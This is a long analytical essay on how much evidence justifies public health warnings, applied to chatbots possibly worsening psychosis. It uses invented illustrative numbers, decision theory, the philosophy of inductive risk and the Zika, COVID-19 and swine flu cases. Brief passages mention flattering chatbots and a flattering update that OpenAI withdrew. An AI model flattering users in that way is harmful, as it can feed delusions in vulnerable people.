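In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a million people talk to a chatbot for hours every day. If the harm is real, chatbots cause 300 extra psychotic episodes a year among them, half of them in the 30,000 users who have had psychosis or mania before. Each episode does as much harm as losing 50 weeks of healthy life, counting the hospital stay, the recovery and the strain on the family.

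An expert is considering whether to advise people to avoid long chats at night, and could address the advice to the 30,000 or to the whole million. Many people will ignore it, so it prevents only 40% of the extra episodes in whichever group it addresses. Each person in that group loses an average of 0.01 units a year because of the advice, equivalent to about 1 hour and 40 minutes of healthy life.

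| | Narrow advice | Broad advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Audience** | 30,000 users with past psychosis or mania | All 1,000,000 heavy users |
| **Episodes prevented if the harm is real** | 60 | 120 |
| **Harm prevented (G)** | 3,000 units | 6,000 units |
| **Cost (C)** | 300 units | 10,000 units |
| **Threshold (C/G)** | 10% | None (167%) |

The broad advice would prevent twice as many episodes, but no amount of evidence would make it worth giving. Even if chatbots were known to cause the harm, the advice would impose 10,000 units of burden to prevent 6,000 units of harm. If the expert found a version that was a tenth as burdensome and worked just as well, its threshold would be 17%.

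How much evidence is needed to justify a warning depends on the specific warning. US law lets the FDA add a warning to a drug's label on "reasonable evidence of a causal association", but *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* notes that what counts as reasonable is open to interpretation. No single level of evidence could be right for every label, because some warnings do patients almost no harm and others frighten them away from a drug they need.

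The probability of harm, p, may also be higher for people who have already had psychosis, because the evidence that chatbots worsen existing psychosis is stronger than the evidence that they cause it in healthy people. Advice to this group has a lower threshold and is therefore more likely to meet it.

### How far a new report should move p

As reports arrive, p should change according to Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

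new odds = old odds × (probability of the report if the harm is real / probability of the report if it is not).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the expert starts with p at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, which is below the 10% threshold for the narrow advice. A clinic then reports a fairly clean rechallenge, in which a patient's delusions came back when she returned to her chatbot, although her sleep and medication had not changed. The expert thinks there was a 40% chance of seeing such a report this year if chatbots worsen psychosis, and 10% if they don't, since some patients relapse by coincidence. The likelihood ratio is 4, so this one report raises the odds to 4 to 19 and p to 17%, which is high enough to make the narrow advice worth giving.

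Another newspaper story about a man who became delusional while using ChatGPT would raise p much less, because such stories would appear whether or not chatbots were to blame. If the expert puts the chance of another story this month at 99% assuming the harm is real and 95% assuming it isn't, the ratio is 1.04, and p rises from 5% to 5.2%.

Fifty such stories would raise p to 29% only if each were independent of the others. They aren't, because reporters go looking for more cases after one prominent story, so stories after the first few are mostly evidence of press attention. One of the fifty might still have unusually good evidence, such as a dated chat log from someone who was sleeping well and took no drugs, and the expert should give that story its own ratio.

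*Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance* recommends judging the strength of the evidence separately from deciding what to do. The same probability of an outbreak can justify one response but not another. Officials might investigate when the odds of an outbreak are only 1 to 100, but start vaccinating only when the expected savings exceed the cost of responding to false alarms.

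### Warn now or wait for a study

Suppose a study due in a year will settle whether the harm is real. The expert could give the narrow advice now and withdraw it if the study finds no harm, or wait and warn people only if the study finds harm. After the study, the public gets the same advice either way, so only the coming year matters to the choice. During that year, the advice would prevent an expected 3,000p units of harm at a loss of 300 units, so it is still worth giving if p is above 10%.

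The prospect of a better study is therefore no reason to wait if the expert can withdraw the advice without lasting damage. Often there will be some damage. Lonely users who gave up something helpful may not go back to it, and people may ignore the next warning. Call this damage D. It occurs only if the warning was a false alarm. If the study is due in w years, warning now is better than waiting when

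p > (wC + D) / (wG + D).

The table applies this to the narrow advice.

| Study due in | Threshold if D is 0 | Threshold if D is 600 units |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 10% | 74% |
| One year | 10% | 25% |
| Three years | 10% | 16% |

If p is 20%, D is 600 and the study will take a year, the expert should wait. Waiting allows an expected 12 preventable episodes, a loss of 600 units, but avoids a loss of 300 units from the advice and an expected 480 units of lasting damage. If the study will take three years, the expert should warn now. The length of the wait can reverse the decision in this example, yet people who call for more research rarely say how long it will take.

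Growth in users also strengthens the case for an early warning. If the number of heavy users doubles steadily over the year, averaging 1.5 million, and D stays the same, the one-year threshold falls from 25% to 21%. Doubling isn't an extreme assumption, given how fast ChatGPT grew in 2025.

A real study might also give the wrong answer. Suppose it would detect a real effect 60% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If p starts at 30%, a negative result lowers it only to 15%, which still justifies the narrow advice when D is 0. The expert should then give the advice without waiting for the study, since neither result would change the decision. If p starts below about 1%, even a positive result would leave it under 10%. The study can change the decision only if p starts between about 1% and 21%.

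In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer worked out a similar range in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and in between the doctor should test and treat according to the result. An adviser can also warn people while the study is under way. The study may be worth doing for other reasons too. For example, a legislature might need the result to decide whether to ban a chatbot, because a ban would have a much higher threshold than the advice.

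### Lost trust and late counts

The size of D depends partly on how people react to false alarms. Roulston and Smith modelled this for weather warnings. If a fixed share of people follow every warning, the best threshold is still C/G, because the costs and benefits shrink together. But if more false alarms make people less willing to comply, the forecaster should warn less often. In their simplest model, where compliance rises in direct proportion to the threshold, the best threshold is about 58% when acting costs little compared with the possible loss. The UK's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, which would be hard to justify from costs and losses alone.

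That result depends heavily on the assumed relationship, which Roulston and Smith call poorly understood. With milder intolerance of false alarms and a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the best threshold was about 30%. For rare events and very intolerant users, raising the threshold saved less than 5%. People can also learn how often a forecaster's warnings are wrong because there are many of them, but they have much less to learn from when a psychiatrist warns the public about chatbots once. Research on the harm real warnings have caused is a better guide to D than any such model.

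If officials wait for a fixed number of reports while harm is growing, missing reports and late reports both delay the warning, and the delays add up. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem for infectious diseases in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*. Suppose that harm from chatbots doubles every year, and that doctors report a quarter of the cases, one year late. The reported number is then one-eighth of the true number. If officials act at 100 reported cases, there will already be 800 real ones, and three years will have passed since the true number reached 100.

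When an epidemic is shrinking, the two errors partly cancel, since under-reporting makes the count fall below the level too soon and reporting delays make it fall too late. Reported cases are therefore a better guide to when to lift a measure than to when to start one. Parag and colleagues conclude that this may justify acting proactively while an epidemic is growing. The conclusion is weaker for chatbots, because publicity can inflate the number of reports and so counteract under-reporting. The count should be corrected for both publicity and under-reporting, which would change p but not C/G.

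### What cannot be undone

Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, such as equipment that has only a single use. In farming, *Economically optimal timing for crop disease control under uncertainty* finds that at any point in the season it is best to treat the crop if infection is above a certain level, and otherwise to wait and learn how the disease progresses.

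But the harm may also be irreversible. *Investing in climate change adaptation and mitigation* explains that money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, which favours waiting, while greenhouse gases accumulate irreversibly, which favours acting early. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, use this kind of reasoning to examine when economics supports the precautionary principle, roughly that lack of proof does not excuse delaying protection.

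The harms that warnings about chatbots aim to prevent are usually harder to reverse than the effects of following the advice. Someone who gives up late-night chats for a month can start again, but a psychotic episode can lead to death or the permanent loss of a job or marriage. This difference favours advising people at high risk early. It doesn't justify every warning, because some users rely on a chatbot when they feel suicidal, and advising them to stop could also do irreversible harm.

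A short wait can be worthwhile if officials are likely to learn from it. *Control fast or control smart* reports that in simulated outbreaks, the number of cases in the first 14 days correlates strongly with the outbreak's final size. Officials who wait two weeks may therefore learn a lot about how large an outbreak will become. Nobody has found a comparable early indicator for chatbots, and two more weeks of news stories would probably teach an expert very little. The time research takes is also a drawback. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* accounts for the harm of delay when it values toxicity tests on chemicals, because regulators have to put off their decision until the results arrive.

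### What rough guesses can rule out

p, G and C are guesses, so the 10% threshold is a guess too, and nobody should treat it as precise. But rough ranges can still rule out some options. Suppose the expert believes that p is between 5% and 40%, and that each value of G and C in the example could be half or double the estimate.

| | Range of C | Range of G | Range of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
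| **Narrow advice** | 150 to 600 | 1,500 to 6,000 | 2.5% to 40% |
| **Broad advice** | 5,000 to 20,000 | 3,000 to 12,000 | 42% to never |

The broad advice isn't justified anywhere in the range of estimates. Even with the smallest loss and the greatest benefit, p would have to be above 42%, and the expert thinks it is 40% at most. The narrow advice could be right or wrong, so the expert needs better estimates to judge it. The estimate of C, the loss from following the advice, is probably the easiest to improve, since one can ask people who have had psychosis what they would lose by giving up long chats at night, which takes weeks instead of years.

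One can also start from p and work out how much healthy life users could lose by following the advice before it stops being worth giving. If p is 20%, the broad advice breaks even only if each user loses 12 minutes a year, instead of 1 hour and 40 minutes. Readers with no opinion about C/G may well have a view on whether the loss is that small.

People who would rather not estimate p can use the minimax rule, which recommends the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome without advice is 300 extra episodes, or 15,000 units. With the narrow advice it is 12,300 units, including 300 from the advice itself, so the rule recommends giving the advice. But it would make the same recommendation if p were one in a million, when the advice would add 300 units to prevent an expected 0.003. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Jeffrey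 (1956) objects that anyone who follows this rule acts as if nature were out to get them. He grants that maximum caution is sometimes right, but says we lack an account of when it is.

Staying silent also depends on guesses. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk to people with a history of psychosis is real. If the expert doesn't warn them, that implies the downsides of the advice are more than a fifth as large as the harm it would prevent if it is. Writing the numbers down at least lets other people see which one they disagree with.

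### The argument from inductive risk

Someone had to decide that a psychotic episode is as bad as 50 lost weeks, and that missing a year of late-night chats is as bad as losing 1 hour and 40 minutes. These are value judgments, and many scientists would say that making them isn't their job. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't avoid it:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
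2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
5. How bad it would be is an ethical question.

Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their scientific work. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We would want to be much surer about the drug, even if the statistics were identical.

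This is now called the argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Douglas extends it to choices scientists make long before they announce a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver twice more, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 settled their disagreements by majority vote.

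A pathologist who counts every borderline liver slide as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to needless regulation, while counting none of them will make it look safer and may expose the public to harm. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could still have inferred it. Douglas concludes that they should have considered which mistake would be worse. The researchers who sorted patients' notes at Vanderbilt faced a similar choice each time they decided whether a chatbot had worsened someone's psychosis.

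She limits the argument to research where mistakes will foreseeably affect people outside science. Values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they are not evidence, and "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains, in her words, a bad argument.

### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey rejects the first premise, arguing that scientists should only say how probable hypotheses are, not accept or reject them. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor vaccinating a child needs to be surer of this than a vet vaccinating a monkey. If a scientist accepts that the vaccine is safe, the standard of proof will be wrong for at least one of them. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each can compare it with how sure they need to be.

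Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability of 20% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. Jeffrey answers that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, adds that scientists can include uncertainty about a probability in the probability itself, and can also tell decision-makers how much new data might change it. For example, a scientist can report 20% and add that the next good study could easily move it to 5% or 50%. This seems enough to answer Rudner's objection.

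The borderline slides are harder, because the pathologists had to classify them before anyone could calculate a probability. MacGillivray suggests that scientists repeat their analysis under different assumptions and leave the values to an explicit decision analysis. For example, they could report the cancer risk with all the borderline slides counted as tumours and again with none counted. This works well for a few large choices, but a study may also involve hundreds of small ones, and nobody could report the results for every combination. Jeffrey's ideal is therefore worth aiming for, but scientists can't fully achieve it.

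### When the public needs an instruction

Suppose a journalist asks a psychiatrist whether people with bipolar disorder should cut back on chatbots, and the psychiatrist replies that there is a 20% chance that chatbots make their illness worse. That estimate is useful because patients can weigh it against what they would lose by cutting back. A patient who mostly uses a chatbot for recipes would lose little by avoiding long chats at night, so a 20% chance of harm may be enough reason for her to avoid them. It may not be enough for a patient who has nobody else to talk to at 3 a.m., so giving both patients the same instruction would be wrong for one of them.

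But besides p, the two patients need to know how bad the harm would be and how much of it they could avoid by cutting back, and most people have no practice in combining the three. Many will want to know what the psychiatrist would do. The newspaper has room for one sentence, and if the psychiatrist won't supply an instruction, the journalist may write one. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends a version of its conclusion. She argues that people who advise policymakers have to make value judgments for practical reasons. The same seems true of anyone who advises the public. A psychiatrist can report a probability without deciding which mistake would be worse, but telling people to cut back, or reassuring them that they needn't, requires that judgment.

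Jeffrey's reply is still useful in practice for keeping values out of p. Suppose a psychiatrist thinks p is 5% but reports 20% to be safe. A health agency compares the 20% with its threshold of 10%, which it has already set low because psychosis is so much worse than losing an evening of chatting. The agency then issues a warning that its own standards don't justify, because the seriousness of psychosis has counted twice, once in the psychiatrist's exaggeration and once in the agency's threshold. The psychiatrist should have reported 5% and, if necessary, argued separately for a lower threshold.

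Another question is whose values should determine C and G. MacGillivray reports the objection that scientists are unrepresentative of the public and have no special authority to decide which social consequences are worse. Defenders of the argument from inductive risk often propose citizens' juries and similar methods. Psychiatrists, for example, can judge how bad a psychotic episode is, though people who have had one may know better. But psychiatrists are poorly placed to judge what a chatbot is worth to someone who talks to it every night, because the users they meet at work are mostly those who have fallen ill.

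## Precaution before the cause is known: Zika, COVID-19 and swine flu

The warning threshold is only useful to someone who can estimate how likely the harm is. At the start of an outbreak, experts may disagree so widely that no single estimate means much, but officials still have to tell people what to do. Officials often appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. In its weak form, uncertainty doesn't justify delaying action, while in its strong form, people should avoid a possible danger until somebody shows that it is safe.

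### The weak form and the strong form

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Principle 15 leaves open how strong the evidence has to be and how much a measure may cost, so a government could study a possible harm, decide that the evidence was too weak to justify the expense, and still comply.

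Stronger versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, agreed in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, requires whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this statement with the Rio wording. A conference on European seas went further, declaring that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small amount of doubt about an activity's safety is enough to stop it.

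For chatbots, the weak form means that psychiatrists shouldn't refuse to advise patients merely because nobody has done a controlled study. The strong form would have kept chatbots off the market until their makers had shown that the products don't cause psychosis. Showing that might have required a trial with about 90,000 people in each group.

European law already uses something like the strong form for a few kinds of product. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but the makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives have to show that their products are safe before selling them. General-purpose chatbots went on sale without such approval, and Østergaard's proposal for compulsory psychological safety tests would treat them more like medicines. Sachs's *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*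 (2011) defends the strong form partly because it requires companies to research the risks of their products. This is an advantage when the companies hold most of the data, as they do with chatbots.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how officials should apply the principle. They should begin with the fullest scientific evaluation they can get, compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, choose a measure in proportion to the protection they want, and revise it as the science develops. Besides a ban, the measure can be a research programme, a notice to the public about possible adverse effects, or a recommendation to a population at risk.

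The Commission makes how long a measure lasts depend on scientific progress instead of a fixed date. That makes sense if research is under way, but without it a "provisional" measure can last for decades. The Commission therefore insists that research continue and that tight budgets do not excuse long delays.

### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Suppose experts consider telling everyone to stop using chatbots for emotional support. The strong form forbids them to stay silent, because some users may become psychotic without the warning, but it also forbids the advice, because someone who relies on a chatbot when suicidal may lose that support.

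He thinks people who find the strong form helpful are looking at only one of the risks. They notice the dangers that are easiest to recall, and they dislike losing something more than they dislike missing a gain. This seems right about chatbots. A man who becomes delusional after weeks of chatting usually makes a more memorable newspaper story than a woman who got through a bad night by talking to ChatGPT.

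Sunstein accepts the weak form, which he calls a truism. It is still worth stating because some people demand certainty. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and regulation would need stronger evidence still.

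In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel tries to defend a more ambitious version of the principle. He treats it as a template with three blanks: how bad the possible harm is, how good the evidence for it is, and what precaution follows. However one fills in the blanks, the precaution must pass two tests, which he together calls proportionality. The first, consistency, requires that the same version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. The second, efficiency, favors the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

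For example, telling everybody to stop having long chats with flattering chatbots fails the consistency test under the rule "if there is some evidence that a practice could lead to deaths, advise people against it". There is some evidence that these chats have contributed to deaths, so the rule seems to support the advice. But some users say that a chatbot reduced their suicidal thoughts, which is some evidence that stopping could lead to deaths too, so the rule also counts against the advice. Suggesting that people who have been psychotic move their long chats to the daytime would probably pass, since they would keep most of what they value.

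Steel points out that demanding better evidence before the rule applies doesn't solve the problem in general, because the harms of the precaution may meet the higher standard too.

Steel's tests are good at ruling out advice that considers only one danger. They help less with advice that passes, because neither test settles how much people should give up for a given chance of avoiding harm. That still requires something like the comparison of C and G in the warning threshold. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* adds that Steel leaves words such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" vague. The reviewer also worries about double counting, since Steel wants precaution to influence how scientists judge the evidence, how governments choose their rules and what the rules then recommend. A psychiatrist who exaggerates p to an agency that has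 already set a low threshold also counts precaution twice.

### Zika: an emergency over an unknown cause

On 1 February 2016, a committee of experts met to advise the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. Doctors in Brazil were reporting clusters of babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head. There were also clusters of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Both had appeared where the Zika virus was spreading.

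The virus itself looked fairly harmless. About 80% of infected people had no symptoms, the rest mostly had a mild fever or rash, and deaths seemed to be rare. The main evidence against it was that the clusters occurred at the same times and places as Zika outbreaks. The committee also saw data it found convincing, which showed that neurological disorders had increased during an earlier outbreak in French Polynesia. A few reports described the virus in fetuses or infants. That week PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, described a causal link as "strongly suspected, though not yet scientifically proven" in its *Global Situation Report on Zika* (2016).

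The committee unanimously recommended declaring an international emergency. Nine days later, its members explained in a short article, *Zika virus and microcephaly* (Heymann, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016), that they had acted because of "what is not known" about the clusters. They contrasted this with the 2014 Ebola emergency, which WHO had declared because scientists already knew how dangerous Ebola was.

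An emergency over an unknown could have led to almost anything, but the advice that WHO (2016) issued that day was quite restrained:

- Count cases properly. During the meeting it emerged that there was no standard definition of microcephaly for surveillance, so the first recommendation was to standardise the counting.
- Find the cause, whether that was Zika, something else or a combination.
- Control mosquitoes and help people avoid bites, especially pregnant women and women who might become pregnant.
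- Give pregnant women the information they need to protect themselves. Heymann and colleagues wanted women to be able to make their own decisions about pregnancy.
- Leave travel and trade unrestricted.

The committee also expected to meet again within three months to reassess the situation.

The mosquito that carries Zika also carries dengue and chikungunya, so fewer bites would benefit people even if Zika turned out not to cause the suspected harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such measures "dual purpose". Their warning threshold is low because a benefit that people get either way can be subtracted from C, the loss from following the advice. If that benefit is larger than the burden of following the advice, C falls below zero, and the advice is worth giving however unlikely the suspected harm is.

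The case definition mattered. Two months later, *Convicting Zika* (Doshi, 2016) described a Brazilian team's review of 16,000 births in the north-east of the country between 2012 and 2015. The team found much more microcephaly than expected, including some from before Zika seems to have reached Brazil in mid-2014. Some of the apparent surge could therefore have come from doctors starting to measure heads more carefully, much as psychiatrists who begin asking about chatbots will find more patients who use them.

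Doshi also quotes a senior WHO official, Bruce Aylward, who had described the virus in mid-February as "guilty until proven innocent", which is the strong form of the principle. This attitude was reasonable for mosquito control but risky for research, since the true cause might have been a toxin or another infection. The committee had guarded against this risk by asking for research into other factors.

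When the committee reconvened on 8 March, WHO (2016) reported substantial new research supporting the link and evidence that people could catch Zika through sex. The original advice, which was largely about mosquitoes, had therefore proved incomplete within five weeks. At the end of March, WHO announced a strong scientific consensus that Zika caused both conditions. The committee met five times in all, and WHO ended the emergency on 18 November, according to WHO's *Zika Virus IHR Emergency Committee*.

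The committee couldn't have been sure in February that Zika was the cause. Its decision was still good, because most of the advice would have been worth following even if it wasn't, and because the committee had arranged to find out whether the decision was wrong.

### COVID-19: the cost of eight days and of a month

Four years later, another WHO committee hesitated over a similar choice. The table draws on *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, a companion to the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Former leaders of Liberia and New Zealand chaired the panel.

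| Date in 2020 | What officials knew | What WHO did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Wuhan had a cluster of pneumonia cases with no known cause | Alerted all governments |
| 13 January | Thailand had the first confirmed case outside China | Published a method for testing |
| 19–20 January | The virus could pass between people, as Chinese officials confirmed on television | Its regional office reported limited spread between people |
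| 22–23 January | China had reported 581 cases and 17 deaths, and locked down Wuhan | Its committee was divided, and it declared no emergency |
| 30 January | There were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China | Declared an emergency |
| 11 March | There were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries | Called the outbreak a pandemic |

The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes another criticism from the panel's main report, about the first three weeks of January. WHO had warned that the virus might spread between people, but kept reporting no definitive evidence that it did. The panel thought WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading this way. It proposed the same assumption as a general rule for new respiratory viruses, unless the evidence specifically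 indicates otherwise.

This puts the burden of proof on the reassuring hypothesis, as the strong form of the precautionary principle does, but it doesn't require any special caution. Many respiratory viruses spread from person to person, so the probability that this one did was already substantial before anyone had studied the cases in Wuhan. The lack of proof shouldn't have lowered that probability much, since nobody had yet had time to look. Experts on chatbots have no comparable history to start from, because no earlier generation of chatbots shows how often a new one makes people psychotic.

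The committee had grounds for not declaring an emergency on 23 January. China had only just confirmed that the virus was spreading between people, and WHO knew of no such spread outside China. By 30 January, there were eight cases of it in four other countries. Members who opposed a declaration also complained that the rules allowed nothing between an emergency and no emergency, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. These members may have believed that the evidence justified a warning but not everything that an emergency implied.

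The panel partly supports this defence. It warns against treating the right decisions as obvious in hindsight, and describes the international health rules as conservative and a constraint on rapid action. It also finds that most countries failed to respond adequately even after the declaration, so an earlier one might not have achieved much. The panel calls February 2020 "a lost month", in which governments chose to wait and see because waiting seemed less harmful than acting.

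Waiting seemed to carry little risk because there were still so few cases. But if infections in an unchecked outbreak double roughly every five days, a delay of eight days triples them, and a delay of 29 days, the length of that February, multiplies them by more than 50. Officials who considered only the harm that the 98 cases abroad were already doing would have reached a very different answer than if they had estimated how many cases there would be in a month.

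### The advice against masks

Early advice about masks went wrong in a different way. In January 2020, WHO advised that people without symptoms didn't need medical masks, since there was no evidence that masks would protect them. At the end of February, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on social media to stop buying masks, saying that they weren't effective in protecting the general public and that health workers needed them. On 3 April, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that the public wear cloth face coverings, and in June WHO began to encourage masks where people couldn't keep their distance.

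The two reasons need not conflict, because a nurse who leans over a coughing patient is in far more danger than a shopper. Still, many people found it odd that masks would work for nurses but not for them. The shortage was a good reason to ask people to leave medical masks to hospitals. The claim that masks didn't protect the public was much weaker, because it was based on a lack of evidence that they did.

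The advice also depended on an assumption about who was infectious. If only people with symptoms could infect others, only they would need to wear masks. But people can pass on the virus before they have symptoms, and the panel cites reviews estimating that 17% to 20% of infected people never develop any.

A recommendation in February 2020 that everyone buy medical masks would have failed Steel's consistency test, because it would have protected some people by endangering hospital staff and their patients. A recommendation to wear a home-made covering would have passed, and following it would have taken little money or effort. Officials could have said that they didn't know whether cloth coverings worked, that the coverings might help, and that medical masks should go to hospitals. How much public mask-wearing reduced infections is still disputed, so it isn't clear how many people the early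 advice harmed. But officials who express more confidence than they have will find it harder to change their advice later.

### Swine flu: several decisions made as one

The swine flu programme of 1976 is the usual example of too much precaution. In January that year, many recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and the senior army doctor there sent samples to a laboratory. Most contained that winter's ordinary flu strain, but some, including one from a recruit who had died after an overnight march, contained a virus related to the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic.

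*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the US health secretary, reconstructed what experts knew when they met on 10 March. Thirteen recruits had fallen ill with swine flu, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it. People under 50 had no specific immunity. But nobody had found the virus spreading between people outside the camp, in New Jersey or abroad, and the ordinary strain seemed to have displaced it inside the camp.

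Most of those present privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They didn't discuss these figures at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgments rather than scientific facts. They agreed that a pandemic was possible and that the country should prepare to vaccinate everybody. President Ford announced the programme later that month.

There was a good reason to hurry. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs, and they had just finished making the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the companies would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that point, after which they couldn't have resumed production for several months. (Sencer was the director of the CDC at the time and proposed the programme, so he had a stake in defending it.)

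But the roosters were a reason only to order the vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg's list of what went wrong includes "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided" and a failure to prepare for reconsideration. The programme combined at least four decisions, which officials could have made at different times.

| Decision | When it was due | What officials could have learned first |
|---|---|---|
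| Order the vaccine | March | Very little |
| Prepare clinics and staff | Spring and summer | Whether the virus was spreading elsewhere |
| Start vaccinating | Autumn | Whether it had appeared during the southern winter, and how the vaccine trials had gone |
| Keep vaccinating | Every week after the start | Whether swine flu had arrived, and whether the vaccine had side effects |

One committee member, Russell Alexander, suggested waiting for more evidence before using the vaccine. He thought the committee should be cautious about injecting foreign material into 200 million people. He made the suggestion so mildly that other members barely remembered it, and the committee never discussed what evidence would lead it to stockpile the vaccine instead.

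A 2% to 20% chance of a severe pandemic could easily justify spending $137 million, the programme's estimated cost, on vaccine. Injecting healthy people carries an additional risk, so justifying it takes a higher probability of a pandemic. By autumn that probability should have been lower than in March, because the virus had not reappeared. Deciding everything in March meant using the March probability for a choice that didn't have to be made until October.

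Sencer and Millar reply that stockpiling was dangerous because the disease might have spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. Their concern is reasonable, since the programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks and at that pace would have taken some 44 weeks to reach 200 million. Alexander argued that people would move much faster once there was a real outbreak, so if swine flu hit Denver, there would still be time to vaccinate Seattle. Nobody knows who was right, but officials could have investigated the question over the summer.

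Vaccinations began on 1 October. Soon, three elderly people died after getting their injections at the same clinic. Investigators found no sign that the vaccine was responsible, and some deaths are bound to follow when a programme vaccinates millions of old people, but the press coverage was intense. Then some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome. The syndrome also occurs in unvaccinated people, so epidemiologists had to ask whether there were more cases than expected, and whether any excess came only from closer surveillance. They concluded that the excess was probably real. With more than 40 million people vaccinated and no swine flu anywhere, officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

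If a pandemic had come, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Sencer and Millar still think the government was right to err on the side of overreaction, although they concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate. They also regret the president's role, because a programme that a president launches in person is harder to change or stop.

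WHO recommended a policy of "wait and see" in 1976, which Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, traces to the limited capacities of its member states. Although the policy looks wise in retrospect, it is therefore poor evidence that WHO judged the risk better than the Americans did. The absence of a pandemic also doesn't show that the Americans judged it badly, because events with a 10% probability usually don't happen. Neustadt and Fineberg's criticism is that officials had no plan for noticing that the danger was receding.

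### What carries over to AI

Advice about chatbots can follow the structure of the Zika recommendations fairly closely. Some of it would be useful even if chatbots did not cause psychosis. For instance, people with bipolar disorder have a reason to avoid chatting all night, because lack of sleep can bring on mania. A health agency that gave such advice could also publish a working case definition, ask clinics to record chatbot use, and set a date to review the results.

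The agency could also make its decisions separately, which officials failed to do in the 1976 swine flu response. It could pay for a study and draft a warning for the general public now, without committing itself to publishing the warning. It could also state in advance which findings would lead it to publish the warning, limit it to a smaller group or drop it.

The argument from speed applies much less well to chatbots. Each infection can cause several more, whereas harm from chatbots grows mainly as more people use them. Between spring and autumn 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about 8% a month. That is extremely fast for a product, but an infection that doubles every five days grows 64-fold in 30 days. A warning about chatbots that comes a month late allows about one month's preventable harm, which may include deaths, but the problem grows far less in that month than an epidemic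 would.

An infected person also endangers strangers, which is part of the case for compulsory measures such as lockdowns. A chatbot user who becomes delusional mostly endangers himself and the people close to him, so it is more reasonable to leave the decision to users and concentrate on informing them well.

Unlike a virus, a harmful AI update can be recalled. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering update for everyone within days, without users having to hear about the problem or believe in it. When a harm comes from a particular version, experts should often contact the company first. Public advice matters more when the company refuses to act, or when the risk comes from something every version shares, such as being available at 3 a.m.

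The same central control also lets a company create a danger faster than an epidemic can spread. An update can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, and a company can bring back a feature it had removed for safety. The three-month review that suited Zika would be too slow. Whoever advises the public about a chatbot should reconsider the advice whenever the company makes a major change to the model, as well as on a fixed date.

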